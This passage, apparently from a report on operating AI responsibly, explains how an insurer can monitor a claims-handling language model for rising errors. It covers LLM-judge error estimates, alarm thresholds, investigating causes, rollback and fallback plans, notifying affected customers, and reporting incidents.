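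Suppose that the judge, which might be a second language model, finds errors in 4% of 1,500 unchecked claims. On another 100 claims, it finds errors in 5% while staff find them in 8%. The corrected estimate is 4 + (8 − 5) = 7%. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, so the limit on false alarms holds whatever the judge's quality, provided that the checked and unchecked claims come from the same mix. If staff check only claims that customers have appealed against, the correction will be wrong for the rest.

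Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small question-answering language model, with one checked answer and 15 unchecked ones at each step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate passed the acceptable limit at step 280. Their method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a method that used only the checked answers. The judge therefore cut the delay from about 250 steps to about 220, and stronger judges cut it further. In their main experiments, they accepted a false-alarm probability of up to 25%, and a stricter limit would delay the alarm further.

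Organisations can sometimes get substitute labels from existing records. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes work by Coombs and colleagues in which a language model extracts diagnoses from anonymised radiology reports and compares them with an imaging tool's results. Hospital staff then inspect the disagreements. This takes much less work than having radiologists label every image again, but the language model can misread a report, so someone has to check its performance too. If it makes the same mistake as the imaging tool, the comparison won't reveal the error.

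### What to do after an alarm

Participants in NIST's workshops were unsure what organisations planned to do with an alarm, and who could act on it. Both questions are easier to settle before an alarm goes off. The insurer could decide that a 2-point rise in errors starts an investigation within a day, a 5-point rise stops automatic rejections, and a single payment to the wrong person suspends all payments. It should name an employee who may take each step without asking permission, even at a weekend.

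Thresholds should reflect how serious an error is as well as how common. Abbas and colleagues would put a fixed limit on the worst failures instead of weighing them against savings. The limit would apply separately to every affected group, and the company would not set it alone. Such limits are hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the assistant wrongly refuses cover in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergency medical claims, the insurer would have to check about 3,000 of these claims from each group and find no wrongful refusals. It therefore makes sense to investigate even one confirmed case.

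Investigators should look for ordinary causes before anyone retrains a model. Leest and colleagues give the example of a website whose software predicts which customers will leave. An alarm goes off because younger users are visiting fewer pages. A marketing campaign for older shoppers may have temporarily changed the mix of visitors, in which case the company can wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger people shop, in which case the model needs retraining. Or somebody may have changed the format of the data, and engineers must repair it. The statistics look the same in all three cases, so the company needs a dated list of campaigns, software changes and data errors to tell them apart. According to Leest and colleagues, this knowledge is often scattered across chat messages and personal notes, a problem that a structured record could fix.

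With a hosted model, the insurer may be no better able than an outside tester to identify the cause, but it can rerun its regression set to see whether old claims now get different decisions. If the decisions differ, the assistant has probably changed. Otherwise, the claims or the rules for judging them may have changed, or the set may not cover the fault.

If a new version caused the problem, the quickest repair is usually rollback, a return to the previous version. This is possible only if the insurer has kept the old prompt, filters and settings, along with an earlier copy of any memory, and the host still offers the old model. Rollback does not help if the problem came from a change in the world, because the old version would receive the same new claims.

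The insurer therefore needs another fallback, such as sending all rejections to staff or letting the assistant draft decisions without carrying them out. Both options require available staff. If the assistant settles 2,000 claims a day and people can handle 200, switching it off would leave 1,800 customers waiting on the first day. Stopping only the kind of decision that has gone wrong may do less harm. Before restoring the assistant, the insurer should repeat the regression tests with the failed claims added.

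Rollback also leaves past decisions in place, so the insurer still has to find the claims that the faulty version decided, review them and tell the affected customers. A useful notice includes the dates, the kind of decision involved, what the company has corrected and how to ask for a review. If the notice says only that "some users may have experienced reduced quality", a customer whose claim the assistant rejected would not know that it might be worth applying again.

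The host and other companies that use the same model may also need to know about a fault. Rao and colleagues found no agreed way to tell them. Public databases of AI incidents use different criteria, participants were unsure where to report bad model behaviour as opposed to a security flaw, and companies have little incentive to publicise their own mistakes. If the insurer fixes its assistant and tells nobody, another company may discover the same fault through its own customers.
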